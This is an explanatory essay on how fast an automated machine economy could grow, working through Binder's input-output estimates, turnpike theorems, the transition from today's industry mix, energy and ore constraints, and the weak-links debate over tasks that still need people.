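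Durable machines are a good investment today because current interest rates discount their later output only a little. At interest rate *r*, a machine that produces $1 worth of goods a year for *T* years has a present value of (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*.

| Life of the machine | Value at 5% interest | Value at 59% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.79 | $1.41 |
| 10 years | $7.87 | $1.69 |
| 30 years | $15.54 | $1.69 |

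At a discount rate of 5% a year, a machine that lasts 30 years is worth more than five times as much as one that lasts three, but at 59% it is worth only a fifth more. A firm in the fast economy would therefore choose the three-year machine if it were 20% cheaper to make. Buildings offer the largest savings because designers now make them to last for decades.

It is hard to know how much cheaper equipment can get. A thinner roof may be fine for three years, but a foundation still has to carry the load and a cable the current. Binder's upper limits for each type of capital would raise the 0.68 baseline to almost 0.85, with about half of the gain from structures. These limits are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements of cheaper designs. Binder's more cautious case applies a uniform 10% reduction.

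### Better-run plants and more labour

Running every plant as well as the best ones could bring another gain. US manufacturing plants at the 90th percentile of productivity produce roughly 40–50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of this gap, since the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. He also assumes half of the improvement only saves labour, which adds little once labour is cheap, so the effect on growth is modest.

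Cheap labour has a larger effect when it replaces equipment. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a person's work for roughly 8% of the current wage, so a firm might use several simple lathes with a robot at each instead of one elaborate automatic machine. How much equipment firms would replace this way depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly they shift between labour and capital when relative prices change. In Binder's central case, half of all industries cut their ordinary capital per unit of output by more than half. But economists estimate this elasticity from small differences in wages, and he applies it to a fall of more than 90%. He warns against taking the results too seriously.

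With all four changes, the growth rate is 1.28 per year, or 1.41 with the more aggressive limits on durability. In either case, the economy would double in about six months. Delays offset part of each improvement, as explained earlier.

### Recipes from 1947

Old production data provide a partial check on whether less capital-intensive methods could work. Binder calculates that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since 1947. It fell even though industry became far more productive, because most of that progress saved labour by giving each worker more and better machines. A modern steel mill may need a tenth as many workers as an old one but much more equipment per ton of steel. The change made sense when workers were expensive, but it increased the capital that an economy has to copy to grow.

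Part of the measured decline may not be real. By 1947, much of US industry's equipment was old after years of depression and war, and its low book value would make the methods of the time seem to need less capital than they did. The 1947 capital data are also limited, and Binder had to fill in the mix of asset types using data from 1963. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, though a general shift towards more capital per worker is much easier to believe.

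Binder has a computer program choose the best recipe for each good from five different years between 1947 and 2017. Recipes for robots and computing always come from 2017, because nobody could make robots or advanced chips in 1947. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough to compare across years. A plant that uses a 1972 recipe must also use 1972 construction and services, so the program can't combine the best parts of different periods within one factory.

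The growth rate depends on which goods the estimate includes. It is 1.12 per year if the estimate includes only goods that can be compared in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and leaves out the inputs for people. It is between 1.69 and 1.84 per year with all 97 industries, better management and less durable equipment. The wider estimate relies on inflation-adjusted values for many kinds of machinery, which statisticians struggle to adjust for quality. For example, a 1987 machine tool may look cheap only because it does less.

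Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. A rate near 1 has much better support, because it requires little beyond removing offices and some substitution among familiar industrial goods. A rate near 2 requires several uncertain gains at once and doesn't account for costlier mining and energy.

### One estimate through every correction

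The table below starts from free labour at emergency utilization. The first four maximum rates and the 0.32 with savings are Binder's. The wear row subtracts 0.02, a little less than his 0.025, because delays reduce the effect. The last three rows increase the result by the same percentages he found from his baseline of 0.68. Savings follow the Ramsey rule with η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1. Doubling times are in brackets.

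| Correction, added in order | Maximum growth rate, per year | With Ramsey savings |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.50 (1.4 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.70 (0.99 years) | 0.40 (1.7 years) |
| Lags of 1 month for equipment and 6 for structures | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |
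| Wear increases with use | 0.57 (1.2 years) | 0.31 (2.2 years) |
| No offices or services for workers | 0.74 (0.94 years) | 0.43 (1.6 years) |
| Better management, less durable equipment, more robot labour | 1.07 (0.65 years) | 0.65 (1.1 years) |
| Best recipes since 1947, instead of the estimate for more robot labour | 1.4 (0.49 years) | 0.88 (0.79 years) |

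## Planning the route from today's economy

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right proportions, which today's economy lacks. Even if robots could take over every job tomorrow, output would grow slowly at first because there are too few machine works and foundries to build the new capacity. The first doubling therefore needs its own estimate.

### The seed model

The simplest estimate ignores proportions. Suppose investors set up an autonomous sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. The rest of the economy has a constant output of *Y* a year and sends a share *s* of it to the new sector as investment. If the sector has capital *K*, that capital grows each year by *gK* + *sY*. Starting from nothing, it reaches

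*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

after *t* years. If a unit of yearly output takes *k* units of capital, total output has doubled when *K* equals *kY*, which happens after

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*).

Binder suggests about 13% of GDP as a rough upper limit for *s*. US private investment is about 18% of GDP, but only 13% of GDP goes into physical capital, and he assumes that the autonomous sector has no use for consumer goods and services. The table shows the first doubling time for *k* = 2.

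| Share of outside output invested | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.8 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 1% | 13.7 years | 8.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.1% | 21.3 years | 11.8 years | 6.5 years |

At *g* = 0.6, cutting the investment tenfold delays the doubling by less than four years, because the sector soon grows mostly from its own output. The growth rate matters much more. Binder gives about five years for 13% and about twelve for 0.1%, which fits a *k* closer to 3. A lower *k* is easier to defend, because a sector that grows at 0.6 per year by reinvesting all its net output has 1/0.6, or about 1.7, units of capital per unit of that output. Using 1.7 shortens the 3.9 years to 3.6.

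The assumption that the new sector could take investment worth 13% of GDP is a larger problem. Much of that investment replaces worn-out buildings and machines, so if the new sector took all of it, the rest of the economy's output would fall instead of staying constant. If only 3% of GDP were available, the first doubling would take 6.2 years. The model also treats a dollar's worth of house-building as equal to a dollar's worth of machine tools, so it can't be used to estimate how shortages of particular goods would slow the start.

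### A bad starting mix in the two-good economy

The earlier economy of machines and power illustrates the effect of such a shortage. On its balanced path, it has 100 machines in machine factories for every 60 in power plants and grows at 0.48 per year. Suppose instead that it starts with 160 machines, 40 in machine factories and 120 in power plants.

The factories make 40 machines a year. They need 12 units of power, which 24 of the machines in the power plants can supply, so the other 96 stand idle. Production uses up 9.2 machines a year. The remaining 30.8 all go to the machine factories, which therefore grow at 0.77 per year, much faster than the economy's maximum rate. After 2.1 years, the factories have 200 machines and need the full output of the power plants. From then on, both industries grow at 0.48 per year.

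If the economy had started with the right mix of industries, it would have reached this size about eight months earlier. That delay doesn't grow over time. Power, the industry that was too large at the start, is the slowest to expand. Its capacity takes 3.5 years to double the first time and 1.44 years the second.

### The turnpike theorems

The best plan in this example corrects the proportions first and then grows in balance. Economists call the balanced path of fastest growth the turnpike, after the American word for a toll motorway. A driver on a long trip will detour to reach the motorway, stay on it for most of the distance and leave it near her destination, but the detour isn't worth it on a short trip.

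Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the name "turnpike" in a 1958 book, though Samuelson had conjectured the result in an unpublished 1949 memorandum. Their proof covered only two sectors and paths that start near the turnpike, and it was not quite complete. In *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, Radner (1961) proved a version for many goods and any starting point that includes some of every good. Michio Morishima proved another for economies in which each process makes a single good. In *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model*, McKenzie (1963) extended Radner's theorem to input–output models with many sectors.

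Radner's planner cares only about the final state. She starts with given stocks and wants as many copies as possible of a bundle of goods, say ten lathes and one power station, after *T* years.

1. Value all stocks at von Neumann's equilibrium prices. At these prices, no mix of processes multiplies value by more than α a year. Assume that only the fastest-growing mix achieves α. Any mix that differs from it by more than some chosen margin then achieves at most δα, where δ is less than 1.
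2. If the stocks are worth *V* at the start and the plan spends τ years outside the margin, the final stocks are worth at most δ^τ α^*T* *V*.
3. The planner always has a crude alternative. She can throw away whatever doesn't fit the fastest-growing proportions, let the rest grow by a factor of α each year, and at the end throw away whatever doesn't fit the target bundle. This leaves her with goods worth *c*α^*T* *V*, where *c* is the fraction of value that survives both rounds of waste.
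4. The best plan must do at least as well as the crude one, so δ^τ α^*T* *V* ≥ *c*α^*T* *V*. Cancelling gives δ^τ ≥ *c*, or

τ ≤ ln(1/*c*) / ln(1/δ).

The limit on how long the best plan can spend away from the fastest mix doesn't depend on the plan's length. If the crude plan loses two-thirds of the value and each year away from the fastest mix reduces the value by 10%, the best plan can spend at most ten years away from it, whether the plan lasts 20 years or 200.

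Those years normally come at the start, when the planner corrects the proportions, and at the end, when she switches to the goods she wants, though the inequality doesn't require this. For a related model, Emil Panek proves the stronger result that once a best plan reaches the turnpike, it stays there, except possibly in the last period.

### Where the theorems fail

The theorems are of little use for short plans. If the plan in the last example lasted eight years, it could stay away from the turnpike throughout without exceeding the ten-year limit. A planner who wanted as much electricity as possible in two years might build power plants and neglect the machine works. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* illustrates the same point with a one-good model, where the best path with a fixed end date gets closer to the best endless path as the end date is set later.

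Some economies also have other mixes that lose no value. Suppose one process turns a lathe into two presses, and another turns a press into two lathes. The fastest balanced path has equal numbers of each and doubles every period. But an economy that starts with three lathes and one press will have two lathes and six presses after one period, and twelve lathes and four presses after two. It also doubles every period without waste, but its proportions alternate forever. An efficient path here only has to stay within the set of mixes that lose no value, which economists call the von Neumann facet. Such regular cycles are unlikely in a real machine economy, since lathes help to make lathes. Cycles can also arise if the planner values consumption along the way and is impatient enough, and her best path can then even be chaotic.

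The turnpike moves when production methods change. Morishima, in a paper for the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, examined how technical change alters the mix of outputs that efficient plans approach. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, studied how much of the theory still holds when production possibilities vary over time. He found that under some conditions the range of prices consistent with efficient growth still narrows towards a single set. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proved theorems for changing economies without assuming that any best balanced path exists. In such economies, long efficient paths from different starting points still converge on one another.

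A machine economy's methods would probably change within a few years, and the mix the planner is aiming for would change with them. But her first steps would probably stay much the same, since almost any fast-growing mix needs far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy provides.

### An application to Japan

The economist Jinkichi Tsukui tried to make the theorem useful for actual planning. In *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System* (1966), he considered an economy where each industry chooses from a limited list of methods. He proved that efficient paths lie exactly on the von Neumann facet for most of the planning period, and that prices have a similar property. A planner can therefore work out which methods an efficient plan will use for most of its length before solving for the whole plan.

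He then applied the theory to Japan in *Application of a turnpike theorem to planning for efficient accumulation* (1968). *Efficient paths of accumulation and the turnpike of the Japanese economy* (Murakami, Tokoyama and Tsukui, 1970) continued the work, and *Turnpike optimality in input-output systems* (Tsukui and Murakami, 1979) is a book on the theory and its use in planning. These studies are a precedent for calculating a turnpike for a real country. They are weaker evidence about how fast a machine economy could grow, because Japan in the 1960s depended on human workers, whom factories could not produce.

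### Binder's route through 71 industries

Binder models the transition with the 2017 US tables, simplified to 71 industries because the 398-industry version would take too long to solve. At every moment, his planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its plants allow. The output of each good must cover current inputs, replacements, new capital and consumption. Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels. Within these limits, the planner makes the final economy as large as possible, with its industries in the proportions that grow fastest.

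The economy has no single doubling time during the transition because its industries grow at very different rates. Machinery and primary metals double within months, since today's output is tiny compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the industries that matter for growth, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses them as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy. The table gives his results for utilities without construction lags. The last row is derived from his maximum growth rates for 71 industries, 0.53 and 0.71 per year.

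| Utilities output | Current utilization | Emergency utilization |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Second doubling | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Third doubling | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Doubling time at maximum growth | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |

An economy that grew at the maximum rate from the first day would complete three doublings in 3.9 years at current utilization, or 2.9 years at emergency utilization. The planner takes 7.7 and 4.9 years, so starting from today's proportions adds about four years at current utilization and two at emergency utilization. As in the two-good example, most of the delay comes before the first doubling. Labour costs hardly affect the timing. With free labour at current utilization, the first doubling takes 4.1 years instead of 4.3.

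These results partly follow from the planner's objective, which requires her to end up in the fastest-growing proportions. The turnpike theorems suggest that changing the goal would make little difference over a long period, but they don't guarantee this for the first two or three years. A planner who cared only about electricity might double it in less than 2.4 years, but growth would be slower afterwards.

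Construction lags and consumption have a larger effect. In the next table, the savings rate is the largest share of GDP that the economy may invest, including replacements. Consumption can't fall below today's level, so the economy sometimes invests less than this maximum. All the figures are for emergency utilization.

| Savings rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1 years, then 1.9 | 5.6 years, then 2.2 |
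| 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then more than 3.3 |

The first number in each cell is the time to the first doubling of utilities, and the second is the further time to the second doubling. Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. In his later article, he gives about four years for electricity to double and another two for it to double again, which is close to the half-year column with high savings.

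Saving more than about 70% doesn't speed up the transition, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand faster, and even 70% would be extraordinary. If people kept their consumption at today's level, investment would pass 60% of GDP by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth. Binder describes the 30% case as roughly today's savings rate, but by his own figure US private investment is about 18% of GDP. At 20%, the first doubling takes almost six years even without lags. His estimate of four to five years therefore assumes people save far more than they do now.

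Binder finds that demolishing some existing buildings and equipment to reuse their components saves a few months at most. The economy starts with about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of this is housing, shops and offices. People are still using most of it, and a house contains little that a factory needs. He also finds that postponing purchases of durable goods has a negligible effect. This is less convincing, because he puts durables at under 2% of consumption, which seems low for a category that includes cars, furniture and appliances, and because wartime governments freed a good deal of capacity by halting car production.

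The model also starts with mature automation. In practice, investors would take time to respond and robots would make mistakes on the first building sites they run, so the early lags would probably be longer than in the model. But the economy may have shifted towards robots and capital goods before automation is complete, which would give the planner a better starting mix. Binder leaves both effects out.

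### Would investors act like the planner?

Prices could partly coordinate the 71 industries as the planner would, even with nobody in charge of them all. When machine tools are scarce, their price rises, and the firms that make them earn enough to expand. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Physical goods would become more expensive in the short run, idle factories would restart, and more people might work in factories during the boom. These changes move the economy in the direction the planner would choose. Theory also supports the comparison, because efficient paths have prices at which each firm's most profitable choice is the one in the plan.

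Investors need to know future prices as well as current ones. In the two-good example, the planner sends every new machine to the machine factories for 2.1 years, then suddenly sends three-eighths of them to power plants. If a power plant takes a year to build, construction has to start while about half of the existing plants are still idle. The planner knows from her equations that the shortage is coming. A private investor would have to trust a forecast, and persuade lenders to trust it too, while electricity was almost free. If most investors waited for the price to rise, a power shortage would hold back the whole economy. Firms could also make the opposite mistake, with many of them building robot factories for orders that only a few will get.

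Mistakes also have consequences for investors that they don't have for a planner. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. This shows how quickly private money can move into a new kind of capital, though it has not yet moved into machine tools and foundries in this way. The paper also warns that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion. A firm that builds the right factory two years too early may not survive to use it. The factory would usually survive, but the next investors would be more cautious.

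In a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, an economy can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. The high level sustains itself because AI capital shifts income to its owners, who save more and so finance the larger stock. But an economy that starts at the low level stays there if investors value everything correctly. Moving to the high level requires a period of overvaluation, and the transition fails if investors learn the truth before enough capital is built.

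This trap seems less likely after full automation, when an autonomous factory might pay for itself in about two years and investors wouldn't need false hopes to build one. It could matter more before then, while robots still need many human helpers and returns are lower. Investment could improve the starting mix during that same period.

Markets could be faster than the planner in one respect, because she never lets consumption fall, while investors could bid up the price of steel and building work and leave less for everyone else. That would free resources for growth, but people who owned no part of the machine economy would become poorer, and governments would probably step in with taxes or price controls. Overall, a market transition is more likely to be slower than the plan. With a savings rate of 30% and lags of six months to a year, the first doubling takes 5.3 to 6.7 years even with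 the planner's foresight. For an economy without a planner, that range seems a more realistic starting point than four to five years.

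## Testing whether energy and materials hold growth back

A machine economy can grow no faster than the slowest-growing input it needs, and a single growth rate for 398 industries may not show which input that is. Two calculations help find it. The first gives the fastest rate at which a sector could expand if nothing else held it back. The second raises a sector's costs and recalculates the growth rate.

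### The payback-time bound

For this test, a sector's payback time counts only the sector's own product. For electricity, it is the time a new power plant needs to generate all the electricity that went into building it, including the electricity used to make its steel.

In the earlier economy of machines and power, a plant that supplies one unit of power a year takes two machines. Production uses up 0.23 machines for every machine made, so the factories have to make 2.6 to deliver two. Making them takes 0.78 units of power, which the new plant generates in 0.78 years.

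Now suppose the economy grows at a rate *g*. Each year it has to add *g* units of power capacity for every unit it already has, which takes 0.78*g* units of power. It can't spend more power than it generates, so 0.78*g* can't exceed 1, and *g* can't exceed 1.28 per year. In general, a sector with payback time *P* spends a share *gP* of its output on its own expansion, so

*g* ≤ 1/*P*.

With many goods, the payback times are the diagonal entries of the matrix (I − F)⁻¹S. The rule holds for any sector the economy can't do without.

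The machine factories have a payback time of 1.3 years, so they can't grow faster than 0.77 per year. They reached that rate in the unbalanced economy of the last section, when idle power plants could supply them without needing any new machines. The balanced rate of 0.48 is lower than both limits because the two sectors have to share the new machines. The test therefore gives only upper limits on growth, which the economy may not reach.

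### Raising one cost at a time

The cost test shows how much a sector matters. Here it raises the capital that power plants need in the same economy:

| Capital needed for power | Payback time of power | Limit on *g* | Actual *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.78 years | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 3 times as much | 2.3 years | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 10 times as much | 7.8 years | 0.13 | 0.11 |

At the original cost, the limit is far above the actual growth rate. At ten times that cost, 86% of all machines are in power plants, and the limit almost equals the growth rate.

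### Energy with present technology

Binder calculates payback times for the sectors in the US tables, assuming that plants run at emergency utilization and leaving out the offices and services that only people need. He compares an economy with today's energy mix to one that runs entirely on electricity from large solar farms.

| Sector | Payback time, today's energy | Payback time, all solar |
|---|---|---|
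| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate, per year** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

With today's energy, no sector by itself comes close to limiting growth. Even oil and gas would allow a rate of 9 per year. The economy's rate is 1.15 per year because all its sectors have to expand at once, and making energy free would raise it only to about 1.5. With solar power, which has a payback time of 1.57 years, growth can't exceed 0.64 per year, and the full calculation gives 0.48. Electricity then accounts for three-quarters of the economy's payback time of 2.1 years.

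The jump from 30 days to 1.57 years exaggerates the difference between solar farms and ordinary power stations. Today's industry gets much of its energy directly from fuel, so building a power station takes fairly little electricity. In the solar economy, electricity also has to heat the furnaces and move the trucks. The two growth rates are a fairer comparison.

In the section on corrections, better methods raised the estimated growth rate to between 0.74 and 1.4 per year. The cap means that an economy that relied on solar farms like today's could not grow that fast. It would need fossil fuels, another source of power or much lighter solar panels.

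*The AI Industrial Explosion* has a separate estimate for grids that use a single source of power. It gives these annual growth rates, compared with 0.79 for fossil fuels:

| Power source | 2023 costs | Projected 2030 costs | Projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

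Solar power without batteries lowers the growth rate by less than a quarter in this estimate, but by more than half in the other calculation. The results may differ partly because this estimate replaces three units of fuel with one unit of electricity. That is reasonable for engines, but a furnace needs nearly as much energy from electricity as from fuel, and a fast-growing economy makes a lot of metal. The estimate without batteries is also hard to reconcile with plants that run day and night. Even four-hour batteries would not last until morning, though a mix of sources would need less storage.

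Binder's main estimate is a doubling time of 1.2 years. His only adjustment for the switch from fossil fuels is to double the capital that mining needs, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. At 2030 costs, he puts the growth rate at 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar and batteries. With the same construction lags, those rates imply a doubling time of about 1.6 to 1.7 years, or three to three and a half years with the Ramsey savings used earlier. Unless energy technology improves, these longer doubling times seem a better guide to growth after the first few doublings.

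### Why published payback times are shorter

Studies of solar panels usually report energy payback times below 1.57 years. Smith, Sekar and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems*, calculate 0.5 years for a solar farm in Phoenix, 0.6 in Kansas and up to 1.2 in Seattle. For rooftop systems with the same Chinese-made panel, pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports a range from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 in Canada. Those figures come from a German survey, Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report*, and its latest edition (2026) puts the typical payback time at about a year.

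These studies measure primary energy, the energy in fuel before a power station converts it to electricity. They credit each kilowatt-hour of solar electricity with the fuel the local grid would have used to generate it. The Kansas grid delivers 32.3% of its primary energy as electricity, so 1 kWh from a solar farm there counts as 3.1 kWh of primary energy. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) points out that, under this method, the same panel takes less time to recover the energy used to make it where the local grid is less efficient.

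In an all-solar economy, energy payback should be measured in delivered electricity, because there is no fuel left to save. If building the Kansas solar farm used only electricity, its payback time would still be 0.6 years, because the conversion between fuel and electricity would apply equally to the energy used and the energy produced. If building it used only fuel, and replacing each unit of fuel took one unit of electricity, the payback time would be 0.6/0.323, or 1.9 years. Building a real solar farm uses both, so Binder's 1.57 years is plausible, though towards the high end for such a site.

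### Poorer ores

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the cost test to mining, starting from a growth rate of 0.79 per year:

| Capital needed per unit of output | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
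| All mining, including coal and stone | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metal ores have little effect on growth because mines hold little of the economy's capital. Doubling the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc lengthens the economy's 15-month payback time by about a day, while doubling it for oil and gas adds five weeks. Binder expects the first several doublings of the economy to raise capital needs two- to threefold for those four metals and about 1.5-fold for iron, which together would lower the growth rate by about 0.02. The true effect is probably larger, because the test raises only capital needs and poorer ore also takes more energy to process.

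Copper is the common metal that Binder worries about most. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today, so each ton of copper now takes about 200 tons of ore. Nearly all of the 800 million tons ever mined is still in use, and doubling the capital stock would take roughly as much again. Halving the grade doubles the ore needed per ton of copper, so Binder assumes that the capital needed per ton rises in inverse proportion to the grade. An economy twice today's size would mine ore with 0.37% copper and need 1.4 times as much capital per ton as today. At five times today's size, the grade would fall to 0.25% and the capital per ton would be 2 times today's level. At ten times, the grade would fall to 0.15% and the capital per ton would be 3.3 times today's level.

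The extrapolation stops holding when the economy is somewhere between five and ten times today's size. Conventional milling becomes impractical at about 0.2% copper. According to a theory Brian Skinner proposed in 1976, below about 0.1% most copper is inside the crystals of ordinary rock rather than in mineral grains that a mill can separate. Extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. If copper use grew in proportion, an economy ten times today's size would also need another 7.2 billion tons, while estimates of all copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5 to 6 billion.

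Long before then, manufacturers would switch to aluminum, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminum cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Aluminum motors are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones. The main drawback of switching is the energy required, since smelting takes about 15 MWh per ton. Replacing 800 million tons of copper with half that weight of aluminum would take 6,000 TWh, about a fifth of the electricity the world generated in 2023. That would be a large demand during the first doubling, but it would not stop growth.

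### Why oil runs short first

A machine economy can recycle the metal in its capital stock, but not the oil it burns. The world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a third of past extraction, about 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital stock. Building a second stock of the same size would take another 500 billion, and transport, heating and other uses in the meantime would raise the total to between 700 billion and 1 trillion.

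At most 800 billion barrels would then remain. The next doubling would need a trillion for construction alone, so oil would run out before that doubling was complete. The one-third estimate is rough, but even if the true share were half as large, oil would last only about one more doubling.

Natural gas lasts longer because the world has used only 16% of it. It becomes scarce when the economy reaches eight to ten times its present size, after about three doublings. Coal resources are much larger, at more than 9,600 billion tons. Binder estimates that today's capital stock took 130 billion tons to build, so the remaining coal could build about 74 more of them. That allows only about six doublings, and he expects burning that much coal to be catastrophic for the climate.

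### Slower growth or a limit on size

Expensive power and poor ore lower the growth rate for as long as the economy depends on them, while a resource in fixed supply, such as land, eventually stops growth. Binder estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW, more than 300 times the 18 TW the world uses now. Energy use could therefore double 8.4 times, which would take ten years at 1.2 years per doubling. If people allowed panels on only a tenth of the land, growth would stop after about five doublings, or six years.

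A scarce material can limit how large an economy gets, but if there is a substitute, it may only slow growth. For example, an economy that can switch from oil to electricity keeps growing after the oil runs out, but more slowly. To judge how much a scarce material constrains growth, we therefore need to know how much of it is left, what could replace it, and how much capital and energy the replacement would take.

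### Where the model may be too optimistic

The model leaves out the time it takes to find and open mines. The first doubling would need as much copper as today's mines produce in 35 years. Identified copper resources, about 2.1 billion tons, would run out before the end of the second doubling, so a huge amount of new copper would have to be found within two or three years. A fast switch to aluminum would prevent much of this shortage, but only if smelters and power plants could expand quickly enough.

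Pollution doesn't appear in the tables unless firms already pay to control it. Mining enough copper for an economy five times today's size would mean processing about a trillion tons of ore, nearly all of which would become waste. Storing that waste safely or capturing carbon dioxide from power stations would take capital and energy that the recipes leave out. If cleaner operation raised the capital needed for all mining fivefold, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50, according to the cost test.

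Siting may be the most serious omission. High-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more because of permits, route planning, environmental review and lawsuits, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*. Owners can apply early so that the wait doesn't tie up capital. But an economy that doubles every 1.2 years becomes 57 times as large in seven years, so they would have to apply now for dozens of times as many power lines as they have. No permit office could handle that, and few communities would accept it. Governments can shorten these procedures when they badly want something built, so the delay isn't a physical limit. The delay would vary greatly between countries, and the machine economy would probably grow fastest where residents had the least power to object.

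## Testing for work and parts the machines cannot supply

The growth rates so far are for an economy in which machines can do all the work and make all the parts. If some tasks still need people, or some parts come from suppliers who expand slowly, machine production can grow faster than the supply of those workers or parts.

### When people must still do one task in 20

Binder argues that a few tasks that resist automation would not constrain growth at first. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short again. That is 4.3 doublings, or a little over five years at 1.2 years per doubling. He expects that someone will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

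This works if the remaining tasks take a twentieth of today's working hours, if the hours they take per unit of output stay the same, and if anyone can do them. The last condition is the least realistic. If only a fifth of workers could learn the remaining tasks, output could grow only fourfold. Retraining would also have to be very fast. In a workforce of 160 million, 8 million people would do these tasks at the start, and the final doubling would move 80 million more into them in about 14 months. That might be possible for work that takes a few weeks to learn, but an electrician's apprenticeship takes about four years. AI that guides novices through each step could shorten the training, though it's hard to say by how much.

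### The weak-links argument

Many economists expect the remaining tasks to hold growth back much more. They call these tasks weak links because they are essential and limit total output however well everything else goes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a person with a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but isn't 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute.

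Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model output *Y* as a combination of many tasks, where *Y*ᵢ is the amount of each task:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, which means that more of one task does little to make up for less of another. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs. Output then grows only by a factor of

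(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

If *s* is one-third, their rough figure for all cognitive work, output rises by less than a fifth. If *s* is 95%, output rises 3.6-fold, far less than Binder's twentyfold increase.

The difference arises because the formula holds everything else constant, so people who lose their old tasks don't help with the remaining ones. If they do help, each remaining task gets 20 times as much labour and output rises by a further factor of 20. The table shows the limits on output when one task in 20 remains, for an economy where people start out doing every task equally well.

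| σ | Freed workers don't move | Freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No growth | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

The weak-links model therefore gives Binder's figure under the most pessimistic assumption about substitution and the most optimistic one about retraining, and the retraining assumption matters more.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how fast automation might arrive. In the simulation, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If machines keep improving as they have in US private business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation suggests that automation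 could take decades to complete. This is compatible with Binder's work, which calculates how fast an economy grows once automation is complete.

There is decent evidence that σ is below 1. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US private-business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%, as one would expect if computers can't replace the tasks around them. The estimate of past automation is much weaker. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each sector and estimate the share done by machines each year. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

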